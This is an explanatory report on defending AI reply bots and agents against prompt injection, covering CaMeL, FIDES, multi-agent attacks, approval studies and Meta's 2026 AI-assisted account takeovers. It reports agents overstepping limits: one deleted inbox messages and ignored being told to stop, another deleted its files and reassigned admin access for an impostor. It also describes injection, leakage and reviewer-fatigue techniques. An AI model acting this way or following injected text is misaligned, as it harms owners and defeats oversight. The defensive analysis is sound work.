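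The labels matter more if the employee asks the system to send a press pass to the journalist named in a thread. The reading model has to find the journalist's handle, and a hostile post could supply a different one. A dual-model system without labels would then send the pass to the wrong account. CaMeL's interpreter records that the handle came from strangers' posts, so the policy can deny the call or require the employee to approve the recipient.

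### The rules in FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses *information-flow control*, in which code labels data by origin and refuses actions that depend on data with the wrong label. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

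When an agent combines labeled data, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent reads an email from Priya about sales figures and another from Marco. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read an answer based on both. The agent therefore can't send that answer to Marco without approval, even though nobody has attacked it.

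FIDES checks two rules before a tool call:

- **Integrity.** Allow a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all of its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality.** Let R be the people who will receive the information and S the people who may read it. Allow the call only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is also a permitted reader.

Everyone can read a public reply, so under the confidentiality rule it may contain only information that is already public. An assistant that had read a friend's private message about an illness couldn't use that information in a public post. The rule doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of actions, such as whether it replies at all.

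The integrity rule would block every reply in the thank-you program, because the decision to reply depends on what a stranger wrote. FIDES can avoid this by also recording how much information a value can hold. A yes or no holds the least, a choice from a list holds more, and free text has no fixed limit. The operator can then write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no but not untrusted free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) similarly lets the quarantined model pass whole numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed choices to the privileged one, but no free text. Values of these permitted types cannot contain an instruction, although a number can still be the wrong amount to pay.

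Developers can already try FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental support for FIDES to GitHub's command-line assistant, and GitHub's connector can label files and issues from public projects as untrusted.

The current version treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which is a dangerous default. If the museum added a tool for reading Instagram comments and omitted the label, strangers' comments would count as trusted. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. The labels can also be too strict, since one untrusted item in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes or hides that item.

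Mistakes in the interpreter can also weaken the protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several in CaMeL. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into a fixed sentence, CaMeL treated the value as trusted, so a visitor's chosen name in "Thank you, [name]" would no longer be marked as untrusted. CaMeL also reruns a failed program through code that doesn't track labels. An attacker who can trigger many reruns can learn one bit of a secret each time, from whether the policy blocked the attempt. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used a proof checker to prove its security properties. This rules out such mistakes in the interpreter, but developers still have to label their data sources correctly.

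### The reply is also an action

The full integrity rule is too strict for a reply bot, because a useful answer has to depend on the question, and the question is untrusted. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a weaker policy for sending messages, in which the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the message may depend on untrusted text.

Under such a policy, code can still take the recipient from X's records, delete mentions of other accounts, permit links only to the museum's website, fix the amount of any refund and withhold every tool except the one for replying. But it can't guarantee that the wording is harmless. An attacker who controls the model that writes the reply can have it announce that the museum has closed, insult a visitor, or write a sentence that a program like Bankrbot executes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same problem with an email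 assistant. The hostile text may have altered the draft that the assistant sends, even if the privileged model never sees that draft.

Confidentiality rules don't solve this either. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace messenger, allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel may already read the content. Otherwise, it requires asking the user. The same policy would allow a public reply containing only public information, whatever the reply said.

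To keep secrets out of a message, code must check what the message contains as well as where it goes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a machine-checked example of a dual-model agent with access to private notes. Under attack, the quarantined model quotes the notes in a reply, and the privileged model's fixed plan sends it. Origin labels block the reply. However, an attacker who can see the blocked request and its contents can still learn something about the notes, so a public error message should name only the tool that the policy refused.

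In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a working agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. Hostile text told the agent to send a secret to the same service, and the destination check let the secret through. They conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". A second check searched for complete lines from the file containing the secret, but two attacks evaded it by sending the secret value without the beginning of its line.

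The experiment also tested a check that allowed only an exact, previously approved text. This stopped the attack in both runs but also rejected harmless reports with different formatting. When the check ignored formatting differences, it accepted those reports and still stopped the attack. This was a tiny experiment with one model, but the museum would also have to choose between exact matching and ignoring formatting if it wanted to approve wording in advance.

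### Free text, templates and fixed choices

An operator can reduce the influence that strangers have on a reply by restricting its form.

| How the bot produces its reply | What a stranger can influence | What visitors get | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text from a model that has read the post | Every word | Conversation and answers to almost anything | False news, insults and commands to other bots |
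| Free text from a model that sees only a completed form | The entries in the form | Natural answers on expected subjects | Wrong entries, or the model's own mistakes |
| Template with blanks | The entries in the blanks | Reliable but repetitive answers | Hostile text, if a blank accepts free text |
| Fixed choices | Which answer appears | Only answers the operator prepared | The wrong answer, or one that looks bad in context |

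These options differ in how much a stranger can make the bot express. A choice among 30 answers carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. A 280-character post using only the 26 letters and spaces can carry up to 280 × log₂ 27, or about 1,330 bits.

A model limited to a fixed set of answers can still leak a secret from its context through the answers it chooses. A random code of 16 letters and digits contains about 95 bits when capitals count separately. An attacker who fully controlled the choice among 30 answers could read the code from 20 replies, even though each reply would look like an ordinary answer about tickets or parking. Secrets therefore still need to be kept out of the context when the answers are fixed.

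Templates are safest when the reader chooses from a list and trusted software supplies the facts. In "On [day], the museum is open from [time] to [time]", the reader could pick one of seven days, and code would take the times from the museum's calendar. A hostile post could make the bot give Wednesday's hours to someone who asked about Tuesday, but it couldn't change the hours. Adding a blank for the visitor's name would remove much of this protection, because people choose their own display names and could use an insult or a command for another bot.

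A fixed answer can embarrass the museum without any prompt injection, because the stranger controls the post above it. "Yes, every day!" is a good answer to a question about opening hours but a bad one to "Do your guards steal from visitors?" Complete sentences that state their subject, such as "The museum is open every day from 10 to 5", are much harder to misuse. The thank-you program has the same weakness, since a post can ask about opening hours and then insult another visitor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related "screenshot attack", in which someone gets a company's chatbot to say something off-topic, funny or damaging and then shares the result.

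The completed form is a good compromise for many museums, shops and public offices. A model can still write friendly, varied sentences, but strangers can influence them only through a few fields with fixed options. An operator who wants a model to read posts and answer freely must either have somebody approve the drafts or accept that hostile wording will sometimes get through. Meta's Rule of Two would also require approval for an account that people trust.

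### When a protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail even when every agent in a system uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinator instructed both. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outsider.

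The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans correctly. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message, including the hostile instruction, as an order from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

This is a loop in which output is treated as a command, like the one between Grok and Bankrbot, but within a single system. Therefore, even if xAI had run Grok on CaMeL, it could still have published a reply that triggered a transfer of money.

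Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed their system by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with the separate channels. These averages cover five models and a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so the results are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

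The fix works because one developer controls every agent. But bots on X usually belong to different operators and communicate through ordinary posts, where instructions and data arrive as the same text.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Its attacks are hidden in material the agent reads. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without protection.

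Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more than earlier results had shown. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own competing system, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved how many of the banking tasks it completed.

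| AgentDojo tasks | Agent | Completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | No protection | 84% |
| All | CaMeL, as reported by Singh and Srinivasa | 77% |
| All | CaMeL, as tested in *SecureClaw* | 30% |
| All | SecureClaw | 61% |
| Banking | CaMeL with policies off | 67% to 71% |
| Banking | CaMeL with policies on | 37.5% |
| Banking | Garby and colleagues' agent | 65% to 75% |
| Slack | No protection, GPT-4o | 93% |
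| Slack | FIDES with policies on, GPT-4o | 48% |
| Slack | CaMeL with policies on | 33% |

The rows come from tests with different models and settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 77% and 30% is too large to ignore. The policies probably explain part of it, since Garby and colleagues found them strict enough to make many banking tasks impossible. Documentation may explain more of it, because CaMeL's planner has to write a program before it receives any tool output, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needed a description of every tool's output to work reasonably well. SecureClaw's developers also had an interest in showing that their system was more useful.

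The Slack tasks, which involve messages and web pages, are the closest to running a social-media account. FIDES with GPT-4o completed about half of them. The same policies without FIDES's method of hiding untrusted text allowed only 20%, so hiding the text recovered a good part of the tasks that the policies alone would have blocked. GPT-4o is obsolete, and FIDES worked better with a stronger model.

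More capable models seem to lose less performance under such restrictions. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels between agents lowered the share for those two by less than one further point.

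Better models can't entirely remove the limitations of separating reading from acting, because some tasks require an agent to take instructions from what it reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that a dual-model system can't complete a task if untrusted text specifies the necessary steps. For example, if a museum employee asks an agent to follow a ticketing company's posted instructions for claiming a refund, a planner that never reads the post can't plan the steps.

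Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* adds 60 tasks that all require this, and includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the user to log in. CaMeL's success rate fell to zero for both tasks and attacks, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which left CaMeL out of its own tests because the system needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. An attack success rate means little without the number of tasks completed, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack.

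Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost banking tasks by letting the planner mark certain untrusted data as acceptable before the agent reads it. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish the real bill from the false one, because both come from the same file. A policy could block all payments based on files, but that would also stop the agent from paying the real bill. CaMeL's developers had found the same kind of attack and considered it out of scope for their system.

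The published success rates also exclude some altered messages. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack, while 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, all in Slack, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting such cases by hand. Some of the excluded cases were blocked attempts that the benchmark had scored wrongly, but others were messages that the policies permitted or attacks that changed only the text. Excluding these is reasonable when testing whether an attacker can take control of an agent's tools, but the operator of a reply bot would have to count a changed message as a successful attack.

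Someone also has to write the policies and update them whenever a tool changes. Willison worries that asking ordinary users to think about security policies will go badly. A reply bot with one tool needs only a short policy, which its operator can write once. A personal assistant connected to mail, files and several social networks needs far more rules, and its owner is less likely to know how to write them.

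How much usefulness a bot would lose under a strict design therefore depends on what the account is for. The museum's bot would lose little, because it reads one post, looks up one fact and publishes one reply, so it rarely needs to change its plan. A personal assistant would lose more, because people want it to deal with whatever turns up in their messages. xAI could protect Grok's tools and recipients in the same way, but people use Grok because it will answer nearly anything in its own words, and it couldn't do that if its replies were limited to fixed choices.

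## How would a safer account agent be set up in practice?

The museum's visitors mostly ask about opening hours, tickets and step-free access, so its account suits a strict design. The set-up below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole, and the museum's figures are invented. Suppose the account receives 200 mentions a day and two people in the press office look after it.

The museum could give an AI one of three jobs.

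| | What it reads | What it holds | What it can do | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Public mentions and the threads around them | A token that can't post | Send staff a daily list of questions and complaints | Staff miss a real complaint or believe a false report |
| Drafter | The same, plus the museum's calendar and price list | The same token; staff publish from their own login | Put draft replies in a queue | A tired employee approves a false closure notice |
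| Replying bot | One mention at a time, plus the calendar and price list | A publishing token, kept in software that the models can't reach | Publish one short reply per mention, on listed subjects | Wrong or badly timed answers appear in public until somebody stops the bot |

Starting with the reader makes sense even if the museum eventually wants a replying bot, because a few weeks of reports will show which subjects the bot has to cover. The replying bot publishes without a person's approval, so its design has to include another reliable check, which Meta's Rule of Two allows in place of that approval.

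### Building the bot that replies by itself

Staff give the bot orders only through a settings page behind a staff login. The bot treats everything that arrives from X as a question, even if it comes from the director's account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which someone changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent took this person for its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

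The software uses separate credentials for reading and writing. X lets a program fetch an account's mentions with an app-only token, which can't post. A second program holds the token for publishing. That token also needs read permissions, and X's write permission covers posting, reposting and deleting, so the second program contains a single function, which publishes a reply. Both credentials can belong to one registered app, which matters because X's *Developer Guidelines* prohibit several apps for the same use.

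Threads and Bluesky offer finer permissions. On Threads, Meta separates permission to read replies from permission to write them, and lists deletion as an optional permission. Bluesky is built on an open standard called AT Protocol. According to AT Protocol's *Implementing OAuth Scopes*, apps on Bluesky's own hosting service can request access to particular types of record or particular functions. The documentation for atcute, a collection of developer tools, includes an example permission bundle for creating posts. Apps can also request blanket access, which AT Protocol's *Scope Builder* describes as overly permissive, so the museum should read the permission screen before accepting it.

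The models receive no direct messages, bookings or passwords. When a visitor asks about a booking, the bot posts a fixed sentence referring them to the contact details on the museum's profile. X's *Automation rules* likewise tell operators to request personal information only through a private channel.

One model reads the visitor's post and completes a form with fixed options:

```
subject:  opening hours
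place:    dinosaur hall
day:      Tuesday
language: English
```

Code looks up the hours in the museum's calendar. A second model writes a reply from the form and the hours, without seeing the post. The software can then publish the reply, pass the mention to staff or do nothing. If no subject fits, the first model chooses "other" and the mention goes to staff.

Ordinary code cleans the reply before it is published. Because the writing model never saw the post, this step mainly catches the model's mistakes and errors in the software. The code first converts unusual characters to ordinary ones, so that a lookalike @ sign doesn't get past it. Then it removes handles and links, including bare web addresses such as example.com, and compares every time, date and price with the museum's records. It holds the whole reply for staff if it finds a cryptocurrency ticker, a phrase from a list of known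 commands, or a figure that isn't in the records. Cutting only the suspicious words would be risky, because what remains may still work as a command.

Even after the text is cleaned, X can add the handles of other people in the thread to a reply. To prevent this, the publishing program should list everyone except the visitor as accounts to exclude when it sends the reply to X. According to an error message quoted by the software company Ordinal, X also lets replies sent through its API mention only accounts already in the thread. This would stop a hijacked bot from summoning Bankrbot to a new conversation, but a stranger could get around it by mentioning Bankrbot in the thread first.

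X allows an automated account one reply per interaction. The museum also limits the bot to three replies a day to any one account and 300 a day in total. At X's prices, reading 200 mentions a day costs $1 and answering them all costs $2, or about $90 a month before the cost of the models. The museum can also set a spending limit, say $200 per billing cycle. Once the account reaches that limit, X blocks all requests until the next cycle, so pranksters could silence the bot by sending 40,000 mentions, which would use up the $200 at half a cent each. The museum therefore stops fetching mentions after 500 a day, which keeps the monthly bill to $165 at most. On Threads, Meta's cap of 1,000 replies in 24 hours is too high to protect an account of this size.

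The software logs each completed form, the facts it looked up, the reply and any check that failed. Visitors' posts are harder to keep because X requires operators to remove their copies within 24 hours of a post disappearing from the platform, so a prankster can destroy the best evidence by deleting the post. The museum's own records still show which option the first model chose and what the bot published.

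Staff also need a way to stop the bot without relying on a model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Before every reply, the museum's publishing program checks a switch that staff can turn off from a phone.

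The switch doesn't help if somebody steals the publishing token, because a thief can post without the museum's software. Staff then have to revoke the app's access to the account, since a stolen refresh token works until they do. A stolen access token works for only up to two hours on X, and 15 minutes in the reference software that AT Protocol's *OAuth Improvements* describes. The bot has no function for deleting posts, so staff have to remove bad replies by hand.

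X also requires the museum to turn on the "Automated" label, link the bot to an account that a person manages, and make sure the bot no longer contacts anyone who says "stop".

### Three tests on paper

Suppose a visitor's post tells the bot to forget its job and announce that entry is free today. The first model may follow this instruction, but the closest option on its form is "tickets", so code looks up the prices and the bot replies with what tickets really cost. The reply is slightly odd but accurate. With a hundred accounts, the prankster could still use up the day's 300 replies and leave real visitors without an answer.

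The cleaning code would have been little help if the writing model had seen the post. "Entry is free today!" contains no handle, link or figure, so it would have passed every check.

Second, a visitor asks the bot to translate "Schalte die Lampe auf Grün" into English. The translation is a command that controls the lobby lamp. The form has no option for translating, so the first model chooses "other" and the bot publishes nothing. If a programming mistake let the translation through, the cleaning code would hold it, because the museum has put that command on its list. The museum can't list commands for programs it doesn't know about.

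The request now goes to the press office, where a friendly employee who doesn't know about the lamp may post the translation as readily as a model would. The reliable solution is to stop the lamp from accepting commands from public posts, a lesson Bankr learned at much greater expense. The bot's normal answers could also trigger a program. If somebody builds a device that reacts to "the museum is open", a cleaning rule can prevent this only by stopping the bot from doing its job.

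Third, a visitor asks for the bot's instructions. The bot itself is one of the listed subjects, so it sends a fixed reply saying that the account is automated and that the museum publishes the bot's instructions on its website. The writing model never receives the request. Even if it printed its whole prompt, it would reveal nothing that isn't already public. Someone could still work out, by asking many questions, how the first model sorts posts and which wording leads it to choose the wrong subject.

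All three tests depend on the first model returning only the listed options, so code has to reject any other output. If a developer later adds a free-text field, such as the visitor's name, the museum will have to repeat the tests.

### How well do people catch bad drafts?

The museum could have a model draft answers to the questions the bot leaves to staff. An employee would have to approve each draft before it appears. The evidence on how well approval works is mixed, and most of it comes from other kinds of work.

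In the largest test of human approval, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code on programming tasks and reviewed its commands. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced a command with a dangerous one. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to argue for its automatic alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But real users also approve 97% of requests to run commands. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a line of code.

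Yan got better results with actions described in plain language. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Only 7 of 34 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. A second group first set a standing rule for each type of action. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved more than the first group did. Of the 31 who were asked about the travel post, 15 allowed it. The session took about 11 minutes, so the study can't show how people perform after several hours.

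A draft reply is more like the actions in Yan's study than like a computer command, so the museum might hope to catch closer to 60% of bad drafts than 14%. At 60%, it would still publish four in ten of them.

Having more actions to review probably makes this worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 items and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer had to check everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when software passed on only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue, so the exact figures mean little. An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately, since anyone can send harmless questions to a public account. In the simulation, when a cautious filter sent most harmless items to the reviewer, a bad action that came after 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of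 approval.

The museum should therefore limit the queue to perhaps 25 drafts per shift and leave the rest unpublished until somebody has time to review them. Few agent systems have a similar limit. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven systems, and none limited the number of approval requests within a run. The museum's employees also shouldn't have to approve routine answers about opening hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The museum's form already does most of this sorting.

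### What must the approver see?

An approver who sees only the model's description of an action can unknowingly approve a different action. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent asked to email a report to the user's boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address and leaves that copy out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown the agent's description, but all refused when ordinary code built the description from the actual email and showed both recipients.

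In that test, the change raised the share of all attacks caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, tried the same idea in a browser agent. It reduced the attack success rate from 68–100%, depending on the model, to zero, and the agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with it in place. Neither team tested human approvers, who may overlook a recipient even when it is on the screen.

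For the museum, the approval screen should show the exact reply below the visitor's post, as the public will see it. It should also highlight every handle and link and show the calendar entry that supports the answer. The software must then publish exactly that text. Kodathala and colleagues checked this in eight agent systems and found that in four, the action could still change after approval. A draft in a language that nobody on duty reads has to wait.

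Rejecting or correcting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests additional confirmation before actions that are hard to undo. A second employee could approve announcements about closures or emergencies, since people may act on them before the museum can correct a mistake.

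The museum can also organise the work so that reviewers stay alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from approval. An employee whose bonus depends on fast replies is a poor choice. The paper also suggests tracking how acceptance rates change with fatigue. The museum could occasionally plant a wrong draft, as Anthropic did with commands, to see whether anyone notices, and then withdraw it.

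Automatic reviewers don't get tired, but Anthropic's still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison agreed that it was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The replying bot is set up that way, while the drafter relies on its approver.

### Costs, and when to withhold posting rights

The drafter may save less time than the museum expects. Checking 200 drafts a day at 20 seconds each would take 67 minutes, and a visitor who asks at night would wait until morning. The best evidence on drafting comes from medicine. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient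 portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that doctors in real clinics seldom used them, nearly always had to edit them, and saved time only in some cases, though many felt less burdened. Museum questions are simpler than medical ones, so the museum may save more time.

The replying bot can answer within seconds at any hour, but it doesn't read the thread, so a visitor who follows up with "And on Wednesday?" may get no useful answer. It also can't respond to a joke, thank somebody for a photograph or reassure a parent whose child is afraid of the dinosaurs. Somebody has to keep the calendar accurate, since an outdated entry produces wrong answers even without an attacker. With only 20 questions a day, the museum would do better to have its staff answer them.

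An operator shouldn't give an AI posting rights if it has to write free text and nobody will read its drafts. Nor should an AI control an account whose posts trigger payments or other actions, unless the operator can disconnect those actions first. A hospital or an emergency service should keep a person in charge of replies, because even choosing the wrong reply from a list could hurt someone who relies on it. If nobody can stop the bot at night or over a weekend, it should publish only while staff are on duty.

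## What can platforms do, and what must they not leave to a model?

A thief who copied the museum's publishing token could delete posts as well as write them, and only X can separate the two permissions. A limit enforced on X's servers applies to anyone who holds the token, unlike a limit in the museum's software. For example, X's rule that an account can send automated replies only to people who have first mentioned or quoted it would stop the thief from replying to strangers.

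Platforms can also cut off an app in one step, wherever its software is running. X could make recovery even easier by letting staff remove all of an app's posts since a given time in a single action.

### The rules on X, Bluesky and Meta's services

X holds account owners responsible for whatever their connected apps do, so an owner could lose an account over posts that a stranger dictated. Penalties range from hiding the account's posts from search results to suspension. Before an app acts automatically, its developer must describe the actions and get the owner's express consent, because connecting the app doesn't count as permission. The developer must also stop the actions as soon as the owner asks.

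Bluesky asks less of bots. According to its *Bots*, it welcomes accounts that post at regular intervals, but a bot should like, repost or reply only if a user has tagged it.

| | X | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Bot label | Required | Recommended |
| Scheduled posts | Allowed, unless they are spam | Welcome |
| Replies | Only to people who engaged first, once per interaction; AI-written replies need X's approval | Only to people who tagged the bot |
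| Likes | Banned | Only if a user tagged the bot |
| Limits enforced by software | Rate limits, and the block on uninvited replies | Rate limits |

PiunikaWeb reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, presented the block on replies as the first step of "Operation Kill the bots". The block is stricter than X's written rules, which let an account promise an automatic reply to anyone who reposts a certain post. X would apparently reject that reply, because someone who only reposts hasn't mentioned or quoted the account. The rule on prior approval is harder to enforce, since X can't reliably tell from a reply's wording whether a model wrote it.

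The block also covers only replies sent through the API, so it doesn't stop a program that operates X's website in a browser, which can look like a person typing. X bans this kind of automation and threatens permanent suspension, but it has to detect the program first. Strict API rules may push some operators towards browsers, where an agent usually has full access to the owner's account instead of a token with limited permissions.

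Bluesky's developer guidelines classify automated interactions that notify a user, such as replies, as spam. Read literally, this rule would ban the reply bots that another Bluesky page allows.

Platforms also influence bots through the sample code they publish, and making that code safer would take very little effort. AT Protocol's official tutorial, *Build an Agent*, shows how to make a fortune-telling bot for Bluesky. Once a minute, the program looks for new mentions, passes each one to a Claude model as the user's message, and publishes whatever comes back, with no output check or approval step. A fortune teller can't do much harm this way, but a developer who adapted the code for a museum would let anyone on Bluesky instruct the bot with a user's authority. The bot also logs in with an app password, a separate password for one program, although Bluesky offers narrower permissions.

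On Threads, Meta controls bots through a daily cap and separate permissions for reading and writing replies. On Instagram, automated systems can suspend an account that posts, shares, comments or reads unusually fast. Meta spokesman Andy Stone described these triggers in October 2026, but in his reported statements he did not say what rate would lead to a suspension.

### What a bot label can't do

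A visitor who knows that software wrote a reply may check a surprising closure notice before cancelling a trip. X's *About automated account labels* explains that labels are meant to give users this kind of understanding. But a dishonest operator can leave the label off, because operators on X normally switch it on themselves, and on Bluesky the programmer adds it to the bot's profile.

X also offers bot accounts that always show the label "Automated by @owner". These accounts have no password or login, so nobody can steal one by resetting its password. An operator controls the bot with a token, which the operator's app can create using its own app-only token. The museum's program for reading mentions holds an app-only token because that kind of token can't post. If the museum used one of these bot accounts, though, anyone who stole the app-only token could use it to get a token that can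 post.

Reddit is also standardising its labels. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that accounts using automation will carry an "[App]" label and that Reddit plans to verify that other users are human without asking who they are.

All these labels describe accounts, so they don't help much when a personal assistant writes some of its owner's posts and the owner writes the rest. X has been testing a "Made with AI" mark for content. A platform could also mark every post that arrives through its API, because it knows which credential was used to send each one. Posts pasted from a chatbot or typed by an agent in a browser would still go unmarked.

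Even a perfect label wouldn't stop another program from acting on the post. The lamp in the museum's lobby reacts to certain words and would turn green whether or not the account had a label. Bankrbot paid out even though its developers knew that Grok was a chatbot.

Bluesky stores the bot label as a value in the account's profile, so a developer could write ordinary code that refuses commands from any account marked as a bot. This would not stop commands from unlabelled bots. Showing the label to a model is weaker protection, since models often respond to how text sounds and disregard the markers around it.

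### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. In the announcement, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said the system could prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes.

Strangers soon took over accounts by asking the assistant for a password reset. Meta's system sent the link to an email address that had never belonged to the account. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the problem from 17 April to 31 May. It may have started earlier, because Telegram users had reportedly discussed the flaw since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief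 master sergeant on the last weekend of May.

Meta notified at least 20,225 people that their accounts had been compromised, according to a Maine filing cited by This Week in Security. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that about 34,000 users were affected and that roughly 20,000 of them had their accounts compromised. The true number of takeovers may be somewhat lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, calls the company's count an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords.

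Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, turned off the tool that day and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made affected users prove their identity and choose new passwords. On 3 June, however, *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed reports that the trick still worked. These reports are hard to reconcile with Meta's account unless attackers had found a second route. By 12 June Meta was telling users that it had fixed the bug. It promised to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms, but Android Authority reports that it kept the rest of its AI support running.

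In the takeovers, the attackers talked to the assistant directly, as its users, and openly asked for something it was built to provide. This was not prompt injection, so a model that ignored every hidden instruction would have sent the same links.

The mistake was to treat a conversation as proof of ownership. A stranger can type anything the owner can, so a conversation can't establish who owns an account. Proof has to come from something the stranger lacks, such as access to the old email address or a device that is already logged in. Platforms therefore shouldn't let a model decide whether to reset a password, change a recovery address or add an administrator. A model can explain the procedure and collect the request. Ordinary code should then check the proof, and nothing the model writes should let a request bypass that check.

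Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the assistant had worked as intended, and that separate code, because of a bug, had failed to compare the new address with the one on file. If so, ordinary code failed too, so moving a check out of the model isn't enough unless somebody tests it. A test that requested a reset to an unrelated address would have revealed the bug.

An operator can do little about a flaw like this. The museum's forms, reply limits and off switch cannot stop a thief who logs in to the account and posts by hand. Only two-factor authentication helps, by requiring a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes attackers completing that step too, but Meta and Engadget both report that accounts with it switched on stayed safe.

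### An account suspended for reading

On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. The coalition was using demonstrations across the country that day to encourage early voting. In an open letter to Meta's chief executive, No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that the account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and came back at 3:03. Its administrators couldn't get in until 5:41.

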